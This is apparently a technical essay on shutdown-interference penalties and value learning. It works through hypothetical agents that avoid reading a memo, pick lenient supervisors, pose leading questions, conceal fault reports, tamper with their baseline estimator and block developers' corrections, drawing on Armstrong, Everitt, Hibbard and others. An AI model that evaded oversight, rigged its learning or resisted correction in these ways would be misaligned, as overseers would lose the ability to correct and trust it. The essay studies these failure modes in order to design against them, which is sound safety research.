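The designer can remove the reward for ignorance by averaging the distances instead of the baselines. For each policy, the agent calculates the gap between the true baseline and the chance of shutdown, then takes the expected value of that gap. For job B the gap is 0.3 under both policies, so the penalty is 6 and the score is 3 whether or not the agent reads the memo. Without reading it, the agent now prefers job A, which scores 5. Reading still yields 5.5, so reading the memo raises the score by 0.5. Each action now has a fixed score under each policy, so Good's theorem applies again.

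The repair does not stop all interference. An agent that learns the policy is strict still chooses job B, because the job adds 7 in task value and the penalty is only 6. Raising λ to 24 would prevent this. The agent would then choose job A regardless of the memo's contents, and it would neither gain nor lose by reading it.

The calculation has to compare the two chances separately for each policy. Job A doesn't affect the overseers' decision, so its chance of shutdown equals the baseline, whether that is 0.2 or 0.8. If the AI instead compared each possible baseline with job A's average chance of shutdown, 0.5, it would find a gap of 0.3 and give job A a penalty of 6, even though job A involves no interference.

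The designer also has to decide which facts fix the "true" baseline. The example uses the policy, which leaves the overseers' decision partly to chance. If the designer also included every detail of the overseers' thinking, their decision might already be settled, and the baseline would be either 0 or 1. Job B's gap would then be 0.5 in every case, and its penalty would be 10. The size of the penalty can therefore depend on how much detail about the overseers the designer includes.

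An agent that can edit its own beliefs can avoid the repaired penalty too. If it made itself certain that the baseline was 0.5, the expected distance for job B would be zero and the score would return to 9. Averaging the distances makes unbiased evidence useful to the agent, but only if the agent doesn't distort its own probabilities. Agents that learn their goals from people can have related reasons to refuse to learn.

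### Is avoiding the memo irrational?

Leaving the memo closed under the original penalty is correct by the agent's own objective, because it yields 9 instead of 5.5. The agent's belief is also justified, since 0.5 is the right estimate for an agent that has not read the memo. Golman and colleagues take a similar view of people, writing that there is "nothing inherently irrational" about avoiding information that would undermine one's wellbeing.

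Some Bayesians would say that reading the memo has a hidden downside. Wheeler describes a traditional view that apparent exceptions to Good's theorem involve a downside of this kind. On this view, reading the memo adds 3.5 more in penalties than it gains through better decisions, so the agent sensibly declines to read it. This seems a fair description, and it doesn't change what the agent should do, but it makes clear that the downside comes from the designer's formula, so the designer can remove it.

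The comparison with people is weaker in terms of who benefits. Golman and colleagues argue that the pleasure or distress people get from their beliefs is a legitimate part of their welfare, so ignorance can be good for them. In the memo example, the agent's credence is in the score only because the designer needed a way to measure interference. The agent's ignorance raises the score without improving the measurement, and it leads the agent to override a decision the penalty was supposed to protect.

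An AI might also skip a memo to save time. Golman and colleagues call it active avoidance only if people know the information is available and would decline it even if it were free. One study they review offered participants tests for two types of herpes virus. To avoid learning their result, 5% gave up $10 for the type most participants considered less serious, and 16% did for the other type. Developers could run a similar test by making the memo free to read and deducting a small amount of reward if the agent leaves it closed. If an agent accepted the deduction under the original penalty but read the memo under the repaired one, the original penalty would be the likely reason it avoided the memo.

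## When the agent learns the baseline while it works

In the memo example, the overseers had settled their policy before the agent started, and the memo only reported it. A working system would more likely learn the baseline while it works, by asking overseers questions and watching how they respond. Its actions then affect what it learns, which in turn affects its score. The closest research concerns agents that learn what to value. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows how such an agent can come to manipulate its own learning, or refuse to learn at all.

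### Cake or Death

In Armstrong's main example, an agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two possibilities, that it should bake cakes and that it should kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Each cake or death is worth 1 if it is the right thing to produce and 0 otherwise. Before acting, the agent can ask its programmer which is right, and the answer will settle the question for it.

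An agent that doesn't ask will cause three deaths, because it expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from them and only 0.5 from a cake. The value of asking depends on how the agent judges what it will do afterwards. In the version Armstrong calls naive, it judges those later actions by its present, undecided values. Half the time the programmer will say "cake" and the agent will bake one, which it now values at 0.5. The other half, it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average, which is less than the 1.5 it expects without asking, so the agent prefers not to ask.

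The calculation is wrong because it ignores that an agent that has heard "cake" will know that cake is right. By the values the agent will hold after each answer, the cake is worth 1 and the three deaths are worth 3. Asking is therefore worth 2 on average, as Armstrong's earlier forum post *Cake, or death!* shows, so the agent asks.

This correction doesn't fix a more sophisticated version of the problem. Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". Asking now leads to one cake, worth 1. Not asking leaves its values evenly split between cake and death, so three deaths are still worth 1.5, and it doesn't ask. If cakes were easier to produce than deaths, the same agent would give up some utility to get the answer. A commenter on *value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, a later post, compares this to a child who knows their mother would forbid a cookie. The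 child doesn't think taking it is wrong until the mother says so, and therefore takes it without asking.

### No action may shift the expected verdict

Armstrong's solution is to require that the agent's actions leave the expected verdict where it is. If C(u) is the claim that u is the correct utility function, then for every u and every action a,

E[P(C(u)) | a] = P(C(u)).

This applies conservation of expected evidence to values. Once the agent is sure the programmer would say "cake", it must already value cake, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

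The condition is not strong enough. Suppose one of cake and death is easy, so the agent can make three of it, and the other is hard, so the agent can make only one. The agent will find out which is which just before it acts. Its expected score is 1.5, because it will make three of the easy one, which has an even chance of being right. Suppose a trusted source is then about to say that the hard one is right. An agent that hears this will make one of the right thing and score 1, so it has reason to avoid the source. Yet the remark leaves cake and death each with a 0.5 probability of being right, so the condition holds.

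The remark does change how the verdict depends on another fact. If cake turns out to be easy, for instance, death must be right. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact h:

E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h).

An agent that meets this requirement and judges its later acts by its later values has nothing to gain from steering what it learns. Armstrong concedes that it isn't clear how to build such an agent and that the requirement may be too strong to be useful.

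### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give more general definitions. They treat a learning process as a rule that takes the full history of an agent's actions and observations and returns a probability for each candidate reward function. The process is riggable if the agent can shift the expected reward function by its choice of actions, and unriggable if it can't. It is uninfluenceable if the history matters only as evidence about an environment that the agent did not choose:

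P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

Here R is a reward function, h is the history and μ ranges over the possible environments.

The running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1. The child always follows the same procedure, but the procedure's type depends on what the child believes about the parents.

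| What the child believes | Type of process | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Riggable | The child picks the career by picking the parent |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | Both parents offer a 50% chance of "banker", but if they disagree, the choice of parent decides |
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Either parent reveals something already settled |

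An agent can still manipulate a process that it can't rig. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can switch the rule so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins instead. The chance that its reward depends on a win for white is one half under either rule, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will switch the rule, because losing is much easier than winning.

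An unriggable process can also become riggable when the agent learns something new. In *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, Armstrong imagines that the learner finds a parent's diary before asking. If the diary makes "banker" a more likely answer from the mother than from the father, the process is now riggable, because the learner can make that answer more likely by choosing to ask the mother. If the parents had agreed on an answer in advance, the diary would only be more evidence about that answer. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable equivalent with the same expected reward function after every history, given a large enough set of possible environments. But finding the diary would still make the original process riggable.

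### Accepting a certain loss

Suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, and that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is right. Asking her yields 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father yields 1. The child therefore asks the mother, accepting a loss of 1 on both candidate rewards in order to end up with the larger one.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that this possibility separates riggable processes from unriggable ones. An agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than some alternative on every candidate reward function. For any riggable process, some relabeling of the candidates makes the agent choose such a policy. The relabeling swaps in different reward functions but leaves the structure of the learning process unchanged. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that every riggable learner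 will accept a certain loss, since its actual reward functions may not lead it to do so.

### A robot that avoids its parents

Armstrong and colleagues looked for these effects in a trained agent by putting a robot in a grid of twelve squares. Money lies just north of the robot's starting point and a stethoscope just south. The father is one square away and the mother is two. Reaching the money adds 10 to the score under the banker's reward function, reaching the stethoscope adds 1 under the doctor's, and every turn subtracts 0.1 under both. The first parent the robot visits determines which function applies. If it visits neither, its score is an even mix of the two.

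They trained two kinds of agent with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action by trial and error, and ran each set-up 1,000 times. The standard agent used the procedure just described. The counterfactual agent's reward function was whatever the mother would have said if the robot had gone straight to her, which makes its learning process uninfluenceable. The researchers judged both agents by the mother's answer, which they treated as correct.

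| Parents' answers | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, by the correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, each equally likely to say either | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the parents were certain to disagree, the standard agent took four extra turns to visit the mother, whose answer was always the same. When both would say doctor, it visited neither and took the money, which was worth 5 under the even mix. Under the correct reward, it earned nothing and lost 0.1 for the turn. When the parents' answers were independent, it asked the father, who was closer, and so went to the wrong square whenever the mother would have disagreed.

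The researchers designed this small world to bring out the problem, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a larger system would behave this way. But the robot used Q-learning, which does not plan ahead with a model of the world. It learned to avoid its parents only because doing so led to more reward, and a system in training might learn to avoid consulting its overseers for the same reason.

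### From reward functions to baselines

Applying these results to shutdown predictions is an inference, but a fairly direct one, because each possible baseline b gives the agent a different scoring rule,

R_b = V − λ|b − p|,

where V is the expected task value. The question "which reward function is right?" becomes "what would the overseers have decided?", and the baseline estimator takes the place of the learning process.

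The naive error can stop the agent from reading the memo even under the repaired penalty, which averages distances instead of baselines. An agent that reads the memo will do job A if the policy is lenient and job B if it is strict. By its present, evenly split beliefs, those jobs are worth 5 and 3, so reading looks worth 4, while doing job A without reading looks worth 5. Reading is actually worth 5.5. The agent goes wrong by valuing each job by its present beliefs about the policy instead of the beliefs it would have after reading. Its present model already implies that the policy is strict if the memo describes it as strict, and an agent that took this into account would read the memo.

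The sophisticated version applies to the fault report. Suppose the estimator starts at 0.35 and changes only when an overseer answers a question, while the agent's separate planning model predicts that the answer would be 0.6. The agent can score at most 4 if it asks, but it can score 6.5 if it doesn't ask and blurs the report until the chance of shutdown is also 0.35.

Now suppose there are two supervisors, and the estimator accepts whichever answer it gets first. The day supervisor would say 0.6, which is correct, and the more lenient night supervisor would say 0.1. Waiting for the night shift lowers the agent's score by 1 under either estimate, just as asking the mother does for the child. But an agent that asks the day supervisor scores 4, while one that waits, asks the night supervisor and then conceals the report scores 9 − 1 = 8, so the agent waits.

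The chess example has a counterpart that developers could easily miss. Suppose a serious fault occurs on half of all days, and the overseers would certainly shut the agent down on those days and on no others. The task is worth 14 on a day with a fault and 10 on a quiet day, λ is 20, and the agent can prevent or cause a shutdown. With an accurate estimator, it accepts shutdown on fault days, works on quiet days and averages 5. If it reverses the estimator's output, it can work through fault days for 14 with no penalty. On quiet days it does best to shut itself down for 0, so it averages 7. The average estimate is 0.5 in both cases, so developers who compared only that average with the overall shutdown rate would find nothing wrong. They would have to check fault days and quiet days separately, as Armstrong's condition requires when it must hold given any fact.

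The definitions also explain why the original penalty failed in the memo example. A process is unriggable if the expected scoring rule stays the same, which is a stronger condition than the expected estimate staying the same. An agent that leaves the memo closed is scored by R_0.5, while one that reads it is scored by R_0.2 or R_0.8, and job B does worse under either of those. The expected baseline is the same whether or not the agent reads the memo, so a perfectly Bayesian estimate can still be part of a riggable process.

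### Whom to ask, when, and with what question

The analogy is strongest when the estimator relies on people's answers. Armstrong's post *cake or death toy model for corrigibility* describes a world where 100 people would answer "cake" and one would answer "death". The agent can choose whom to ask, ask nobody, or remove its own learning process. It also creates the next generation of 1,000 people and decides how many of each kind to include before it asks. An AI that schedules on-call staff would have a limited version of that last power, since it could put lenient supervisors on duty when it expects faults.

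The agent can also choose when and how to question people. Armstrong's 2015 paper mentions asking people when they are tired, using ambiguous terms, and posing leading questions or convenient hypothetical cases. It cites the trolley problem, in which people react differently to diverting a train onto someone than to pushing someone in front of it, though the two cases are formally similar. An overseer might give different answers to "Would you stop a job that is 95% complete because of one warning?" and "Would you let a system keep running after it reported a fault?", even if both describe the same incident. *Proper value learning through indifference* adds that an agent could bias its learning just by choosing the order in which it processes evidence. This would work well on an estimator that stops at the first clear answer.

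The agent can use any of these methods without making a false statement or accessing the estimator's code, and each one looks much like ordinary consultation. Banning consultation would deprive the estimator of its best evidence. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, which is a problem for any baseline estimator that overseers should be able to correct. *Reward function learning*, another of Armstrong's posts, suggests that a little rigging may be acceptable in exchange for other good qualities, and calls for research on how to measure and limit it.

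### The baseline is a fact about people

The analogy is weaker in one important respect, because a baseline is a prediction, not a value. In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong argues that preferences are not simply facts about the universe, so an AI needs assumptions that connect behavior to preferences. For example, someone who keeps ordering the same dish probably likes it, but perhaps not if they owe money to the mobster who owns the restaurant. By contrast, what the overseers would have done without interference is a fact that doesn't depend on what the agent does later. A baseline estimator could therefore be uninfluenceable if it treats each answer as evidence about that fact.

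A problem arises when the estimator treats the answer as determining the baseline. Armstrong makes much the same point about values in the comments on *Reward function learning*, saying that the problem arises if a program treats a person's answer as an endorsement and not as information. A commenter on *Cake, or death!* notes that the sophisticated problem seems to disappear if each possible world includes what the programmer would say if asked. A baseline already has this form because it is counterfactual.

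The researcher Rohin Shah argues that a single Bayesian agent can't profitably rig what it learns about a fixed but unknown reward function. He says the part of an AI that acts can trick the part that estimates only if the estimator is badly calibrated or lacks information that the acting part has. In his post on updating assumptions, Armstrong replies that some rules only look Bayesian. One example is "start at 50–50 and update on what the programmer says", which an agent can rig by influencing the programmer. Shah's argument seems stronger for baselines, because there is a fact for the agent to be uncertain about. It favors predicting the baseline with the agent's planning model, since a separate estimator may well lack some of the planner's information.

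Even an uninfluenceable estimator can be wrong. *Reward function learning* describes a robot that takes instructions from an infant who answers at random. The robot may be learning a fact it can't change, but it is the wrong fact. An estimator whose fixed rule is to consult only the most lenient supervisor would have the same fault.

Overseers may also have no settled view until someone asks them, and their views can change during a job. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study AI systems that can change the people whose preferences they serve. In one example, a system can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially rates his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but after converting, he rates each further exposure at +100. A system that scores each step by Bob's views at the time will convert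 him if the interaction lasts more than two steps. A system that uses his initial views will not convert him, but it would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which views should count, and find that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

A baseline estimator must similarly choose which of the overseers' views to use. Using their current views leaves the agent free to persuade them, but using their views from the start of the job ignores what they would have learned anyway, such as from a safety bulletin released that afternoon. An estimator that accounts for such outside changes avoids both problems, but someone still has to decide which of the agent's own explanations count as interference. Armstrong contrasts an AI that talks a person into trying strawberries, which they come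 to love, with one that forces heroin on a person, who then asks for more. Both people end up endorsing the change, so the AI can distinguish the cases only if its designers have built in human judgments about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

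## Judging plans by the current predictive model

An agent gains from altering its baseline estimator because the altered estimator then sets its penalty. In the fault-report example, this raised the score of concealment from −1 to 8. A designer can remove this gain with current-model evaluation, in which the agent scores every future outcome of a plan with the predictive model it has when it chooses, even if the plan would change that model.

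Researchers first developed this rule for changes to an agent's goals and later extended it to changes in its beliefs. The rule removes the gain from altering the estimator, but it can give an agent a reason to stop developers from correcting a faulty one.

### From goals to beliefs

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. The program makes a change only after proving that switching to the new code yields more expected utility than keeping the old code. This test also applies to the utility function, so the program can replace that function only if it proves that the replacement is better by the old function's standard.

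This test protects whatever the present utility function measures, which may not be what the designer cares about. Schmidhuber notes that if a machine gets the most reward by endlessly repeating one action that activates its pleasure centre, it may delete most of its own software. An agent with an interference penalty has a similar weakness if its present utility function counts the penalty that its later estimator will compute, because altering the estimator to compute a smaller penalty then counts as an improvement. The utility function therefore has to refer explicitly to the present estimator.

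Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, considers an agent that infers a model of the world from its actions and observations, then computes utility from that model instead of directly from its observations. He compares this to judging that his dogs are reasonably happy when he can neither see nor hear them, because he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He proves that an agent will not replace its utility function if it changes itself only for a strict gain, discounts the future at a constant rate, and has a program that nothing in the environment can read or alter.

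The proof does not give the agent a way to choose a better prediction model. Hibbard explains that an agent can't use its existing model's predictions of the future to evaluate a more accurate model. For example, if the existing model's estimate is 0.1, an estimate of 0.6 will look like an error even if it is correct. The agent has to learn the better model from its history.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan et al., 2016) compares three agents that can rewrite themselves. In its example, a chess program rewarded for winning finds a bug in its text interface. Typing a certain command replaces the program's utility function with one that always returns the maximum score.

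| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects later actions to follow | What it does about the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Either its present or its future policy | Uses it |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Is indifferent, so it may use it by accident |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its future policy | Avoids it, because its later self would play worse chess |

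"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" proves that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only change itself in ways that keep its actions optimal under its original utility function.

These results cover changes to goals and policies, because the paper assumes that self-modification does not affect the agent's beliefs. They extend easily to a separate baseline estimator, because each baseline gives the agent a different scoring rule, so altering the estimator amounts to altering the utility function. But if the estimator is part of the agent's general model, altering it also changes the agent's forecasts, which violates the paper's assumption.

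### The objective before and after

Everitt and colleagues, in their paper on reward tampering, express the rule as a change of one subscript. An ordinary agent maximises the expected value of

Σ_t R(S_t; Θ_t),

where S_t is the state of the world at a future time t and Θ_t is the reward function in force at that time. Under the new rule, an agent choosing at time k maximises the expected value of

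Σ_t R(S_t; Θ_k).

The agent now evaluates the whole future using the reward function from time k. It might score higher with a different function, but it can't influence this one, which is already in place when the agent acts.

The interference penalty can change in the same way. Let M_t be the predictive model at time t and b(M_t) its baseline estimate. The score V − λ|b(M_t) − p| becomes V − λ|b(M_k) − p|. With λ = 20 and a present estimate of 0.6, the three plans have the following scores.

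| Plan | Score with the later estimator | Score with the current estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the fault report visible | 4 | 4 |
| Conceal the fault report | −1 | −1 |
| Alter the estimator, then conceal the report | 9 − 1 − 0 = 8 | 9 − 1 − 10 = −2 |

Tampering with the estimator is now worse for the agent than concealment alone, because the agent loses 1 by tampering and gains nothing. Raising λ also works again because the gap it multiplies is no longer zero. Any λ above 10 deters concealment, with or without tampering.

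Everitt, Kumar and Hutter ran a small test of the rule for reward functions in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. They built a grid containing rocks, diamonds and movable words that describe what earns reward. The users wanted diamonds, but there were more rocks, so an agent could earn the most by pushing the reward word and then collecting rocks. A standard agent quickly learned to do this. An agent that followed the current description did not tamper, and it collected less reward but did much better at gathering diamonds.

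That agent learned one value function for rocks and one for diamonds, and used the current description to choose which to maximise. An agent with an interference penalty could similarly learn to forecast task value and the chance of shutdown separately, then combine them using its current baseline estimate. Designers would have to build in this method. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that model-free agents, which learn the value of actions without modelling their consequences, do not judge future scenarios by a current utility function. If developers trained such an agent on whatever penalty the estimator produced, it could learn to tamper because tampering had led to lower penalties.

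### Reading the agent's beliefs instead of its inputs

Keeping the estimator's code fixed does not protect it from false inputs. Suppose the agent leaves the code alone but spends 1 to give the estimator a doctored fault report. The current code returns 0.1 for that report. If the agent then conceals the real report from the overseers, it scores 8 again, even though it judges the plan by its current estimator.

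To address false inputs, Everitt and colleagues adopt Hibbard's proposal that the reward function should take the agent's belief state as its input instead of raw observations. A belief state summarises the agent's past actions and observations, and the predictive model uses it to forecast what the agent will observe next. It could be a list of probabilities for possible states of the world, or the internal state of a neural network. Because the belief state takes the agent's own actions into account, an agent that has doctored a report need not believe it. If the penalty depends on that belief, the estimate stays at 0.6 and the plan scores −2.

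They illustrate this with a robot that can add fake diamonds to its own view, as if by taping pictures to its camera lens. A reward function based on the camera image would count the fakes. But the robot can later clear its view, so tracking the real diamonds helps a model predict what the robot will see afterward. The reward function can use that information.

The same reasoning is weaker for a baseline. Everitt and colleagues note that training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent progress on a task only if some possible observation would reveal it. Once the agent has interfered, no later observation shows what the overseers would have done without the interference. The model might still represent the baseline, because predicting people's reactions in ordinary cases requires similar knowledge. But training on observations would not directly correct its errors in the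 cases that matter most, where the agent has interfered.

The penalty also has to refer to the right part of the agent's belief state. In Hibbard's design, the utility function starts as a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", which the agent has to match to something in the model it has learned. "What the overseers would have decided without interference" is harder to match than a person's health, and an agent might wrongly match it to what the overseers are now likely to decide, which would make the penalty zero for every plan. Everitt and colleagues warn that if the reward function misreads belief states, an agent may be able to exploit the error.

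Reading the agent's beliefs from its current model also does not stop it from avoiding evidence. Hibbard's agents keep observing the world because their utility depends on accurate estimates. One such agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts the next value of a variable it can observe, and it averages 0.875 if it keeps watching and 0.5 if it blinds itself. The original interference penalty does not reward accuracy. In the memo example, an agent that leaves the memo unread has a belief of 0.5 under its current model, and it still scores 9 instead of 5.5. The designer therefore needs both the repaired penalty and current-model evaluation.

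### Fixing the model without fixing the estimate

Everitt and colleagues propose a design in which the agent holds its predictive model fixed when judging a plan but lets its beliefs change with new observations. They write B_t^k for the belief state at time t according to the model held at time k. This belief state includes every observation up to time t, so the agent can plan to learn something and then act on it.

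If the designer fixes the model but lets the estimate change, the agent predicts that its present model will give an estimate of 0.2 or 0.8 after it sees the memo. It values each job by the estimate it will have then, so it reads the memo. A designer who fixed the present estimate instead would reproduce Armstrong's naive error, and the agent would leave the memo unread even under the repaired penalty.

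But holding the model fixed also preserves any fault in how it learns. The estimator described earlier accepts the first supervisor's answer. If the agent waits for the lenient night supervisor, its current estimator will output 0.1 instead of 0.6 without being altered, and concealing the report still scores 8.

Current-model evaluation therefore does not by itself satisfy Armstrong's condition that the agent's choice of action must not change the expected verdict. It determines which estimator is used to judge the plan, but not how the estimate responds to the agent's actions. An estimator that accounted for the agent's choice of supervisor would keep its estimate at 0.6, and the plan would score −2. The agent's general planning model may well have information about that choice, but a separate module may not.

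### Two ways to plan for a changing model

Developers will usually keep training a predictive model after the agent starts work, so the agent may use a different model for later decisions than for earlier ones. This can change the agent's behaviour even if nothing in the world has changed. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a model that represents 90% confidence in the first of two possible states as (0.9, 0.1). If a later model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), a reward function that still interprets the numbers in the old order will reward the opposite behaviour.

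An agent that uses current-model evaluation can handle future changes to its predictive model in two ways. A change-anticipating planner ("TI-considering" in the literature, where TI stands for time-inconsistency) predicts that its later self will act on the changed model, but judges the results by its current one. A change-ignoring planner ("TI-ignoring") chooses as if its current model would guide all its later actions.

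Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, had already expressed the difference as two predictions about a policy π:

μ(· | do(π_t = π)) and μ(· | do(π_{t:∞} = π)).

A change-anticipating planner predicts what happens if the agent adopts policy π now, given that something may change the policy later. A change-ignoring planner predicts what would happen if the agent followed π forever.

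In their later paper, Everitt and colleagues claim that when an agent's rewards depend on its belief states, a change-anticipating planner may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model (Claim 8). In the causal influence diagram, a path runs from the agent's first action to its next model, then to its next action, and then to the rewards that the first model assigns. By keeping its model unchanged, the agent can make its later self pursue the same objective.

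Claim 9 is that a change-ignoring planner has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model. The planner assumes that it will use its current model to choose every later action, so the diagram has no path from its first action through a later model to its rewards. Claim 9 is firmer than Claim 8 because a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can't establish one.

Another grid of rocks and diamonds illustrates the same difference for reward functions. The agent's reward function wrongly favours rocks at first, but visiting the user's square corrects it. A change-anticipating planner avoids the user and gathers rocks, while a change-ignoring planner doesn't avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds, as intended. A standard agent, which uses neither rule, rewrites its reward function to reward both rocks and diamonds and gathers everything.

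### What the two claims assume

Both claims assume a fixed reward function, which here means that the agent can't change the penalty formula. Otherwise, it could leave its estimator alone and set λ to zero. A change-anticipating planner could also offset a correction to its estimator. If developers were about to raise its estimate from 0.1 to 0.6, it could accept the correction but keep its later behaviour the same by changing the formula to subtract 0.5 from every estimate. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent can preserve its objective by pairing a change in its model with a matching change in its reward function. Their combined design therefore uses a change-ignoring planner and judges plans by the current model and the current reward function.

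Both claims also assume that the predictive model is private, meaning that neither the model nor its belief states affect the world except through the agent's actions. This is hard to ensure for a baseline estimator, because overseers have good reason to look at its output. Suppose developers assign a larger task, worth 15 instead of 10, to any agent whose estimator reads 0.1, because they take a low reading as a sign that the overseers trust the agent. Altering the reading while leaving the fault report visible lowers the agent's score by 1. The agent's current estimator gives no gap between b and p, so tampering scores 0.4 × 15 − 1 = 5, compared with 4 without tampering. The agent gains only because people respond to the false reading, since its penalty is zero in both cases.

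Claim 9 also requires the agent to assume, when planning, that its later selves will not treat changes in the model as information about the world. Otherwise it might alter the estimator just to see whether anyone repaired it, which would reveal how closely the overseers were watching. Everitt and colleagues raise a similar concern about reward functions, noting that the agent could learn something useful from a user's reaction to a change.

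They expect that real systems will often not fully meet assumptions like these, and recommend judging case by case how much each failure matters. Privacy seems the most doubtful assumption for a baseline estimator. Developers could reduce the problem by not basing any decision about the agent on the estimator's output, but they would then lose one of the main benefits of being able to inspect it.

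### A correction the agent would block

Suppose a separate estimator wrongly outputs 0.1, and developers are about to correct it to 0.6. The agent also has a planning model that accurately predicts a 0.6 chance of shutdown if the fault report stays visible. After the correction, the agent would leave the report visible, because that would score 4 and concealing it would score −1. But a change-anticipating planner judges these outcomes by its current estimator.

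| Plan | Judged by the current estimate, 0.1 | Judged by the correct baseline, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the correction, then leave the report visible | 4 − 10 = −6 | 4 |
| Block the correction, then conceal the report | 9 − 0 = 9 | 9 − 10 = −1 |

The planner blocks the correction, and it would give up almost 15 in task value to do so. Its faulty estimator predicts that the overseers would almost certainly have let the agent run, so the planner treats leaving the report visible as interference. The penalty that should stop the agent from concealing the report therefore gives it an extra reason to conceal it.

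The agent could block the correction by refusing an update, deleting the logs that show the estimator's mistakes, or persuading the developers that 0.1 is right. A more accurate planning model would make it better at all three. In this example, the penalty would not discourage any of them, because it measures only the effect on shutdown, and the faulty estimator rates that effect favorably.

The preservation problem resembles Armstrong's naive error. The agent foresees what it will do after the correction but judges that choice by an estimate that the correction would replace. Everitt and colleagues anticipated this kind of problem in 2016, noting that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to fix a badly specified utility function, and that if its utility function is supposed to change as it learns, it will want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn.

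The problem is less severe if the agent's model treats a correction as evidence. Suppose the agent assigns probability q to the corrected figure of 0.6 and probability 1 − q to the old figure of 0.1, and uses the repaired penalty. Leaving the report visible then scores

4 − 10(1 − q) = 10q − 6,

and concealing it scores

9 − 10q.

The agent prefers to leave the report visible if q is above 0.75, so it has no reason to block a correction it trusts this much. If q is 0.5, it would still give up to 5 to block the correction. Using a separate estimator that always outputs 0.1 has the same effect as setting q to zero, no matter how trustworthy the developers are according to the planning model.

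*The Veto Variable* argues that an agent has reason to weaken human overrides. The argument similarly assumes that the agent sees no value in an override as a correction of its goal or its mistakes. An agent that expects oversight to improve its decisions has a reason to keep it. For baseline estimates, this favours a model that can represent its own possible errors and treats developers' corrections as information about them. This would not help if the model were also confidently wrong about the developers.

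### The price of ignoring change

A change-ignoring planner would not block the correction. It plans to conceal the report whether or not the correction arrives, so it values both futures at 9 and would give up nothing to prevent the change. Once corrected, it follows the new estimate and leaves the report visible. This is an advantage for overseers who expect to find mistakes, but this kind of planner also has three drawbacks.

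The planner may start work that it later abandons or reverses. Suppose that concealing tomorrow's fault report requires building a filter today, which lowers the planner's score by 2, and that the correction will arrive overnight. The planner expects to score 9 − 2 = 7 and builds the filter. By morning its estimator outputs 0.6, so it leaves the report visible and scores 4 − 2 = 2. An agent that anticipated the correction but couldn't block it would not have built the filter. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that moves rocks into a goal area, then has to remove them when its reward function starts to favour diamonds. Such reversals could do more harm if, for example, a system had switched off a backup log expecting to switch it on again later.

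The planner also has no reason to protect an accurate model from damage. Everitt and colleagues (2016) prove that an ignorant agent is indifferent between modifying itself and not, so it may damage itself by accident. Even a tiny benefit could then lead it to choose a damaging change. Suppose the estimator correctly reads 0.6, and the agent could gain 0.1 in task value by deleting records of past shutdowns to free disk space. Without those records, the estimator will read 0.1. A change-ignoring planner expects to leave the fault report visible either way, so it values deleting the records at 4.1 and keeping them at 4, and it deletes them. The estimator then reads 0.1, and the planner conceals the report.

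A change-anticipating planner would foresee the concealment and judge it by its present estimate. Deleting the records would score 9 + 0.1 − 10 = −0.9, so it would keep them. The same motive leads this planner to block a needed correction and to protect an accurate estimator from the planner's own mistakes and other people's tampering. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two planners depends on whether it is more important for the agent to protect its reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. For a baseline estimator, letting developers make changes seems more important early on, when they are still likely to find errors. They can also protect the estimator in other ways, such as keeping backups and comparing its readings over time.

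Developers may not always make this choice deliberately, because a training algorithm can favour one kind of planner. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some versions of SARSA, an algorithm that values each action according to what the agent actually does next, may naturally anticipate change. Q-learning, which values each action as if the best-looking action would follow, may naturally ignore it. They also caution that a change-ignoring planner optimises for a hypothetical future, which may limit how developers can train it.

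Both planners act on a wrong model for as long as they have it. If the estimator gives 0.1 today, an agent handling a fault report today will conceal the report, even if developers will correct the estimator tomorrow. Current-model evaluation removes the gain from making the estimate worse but does not correct an estimate that is already wrong.

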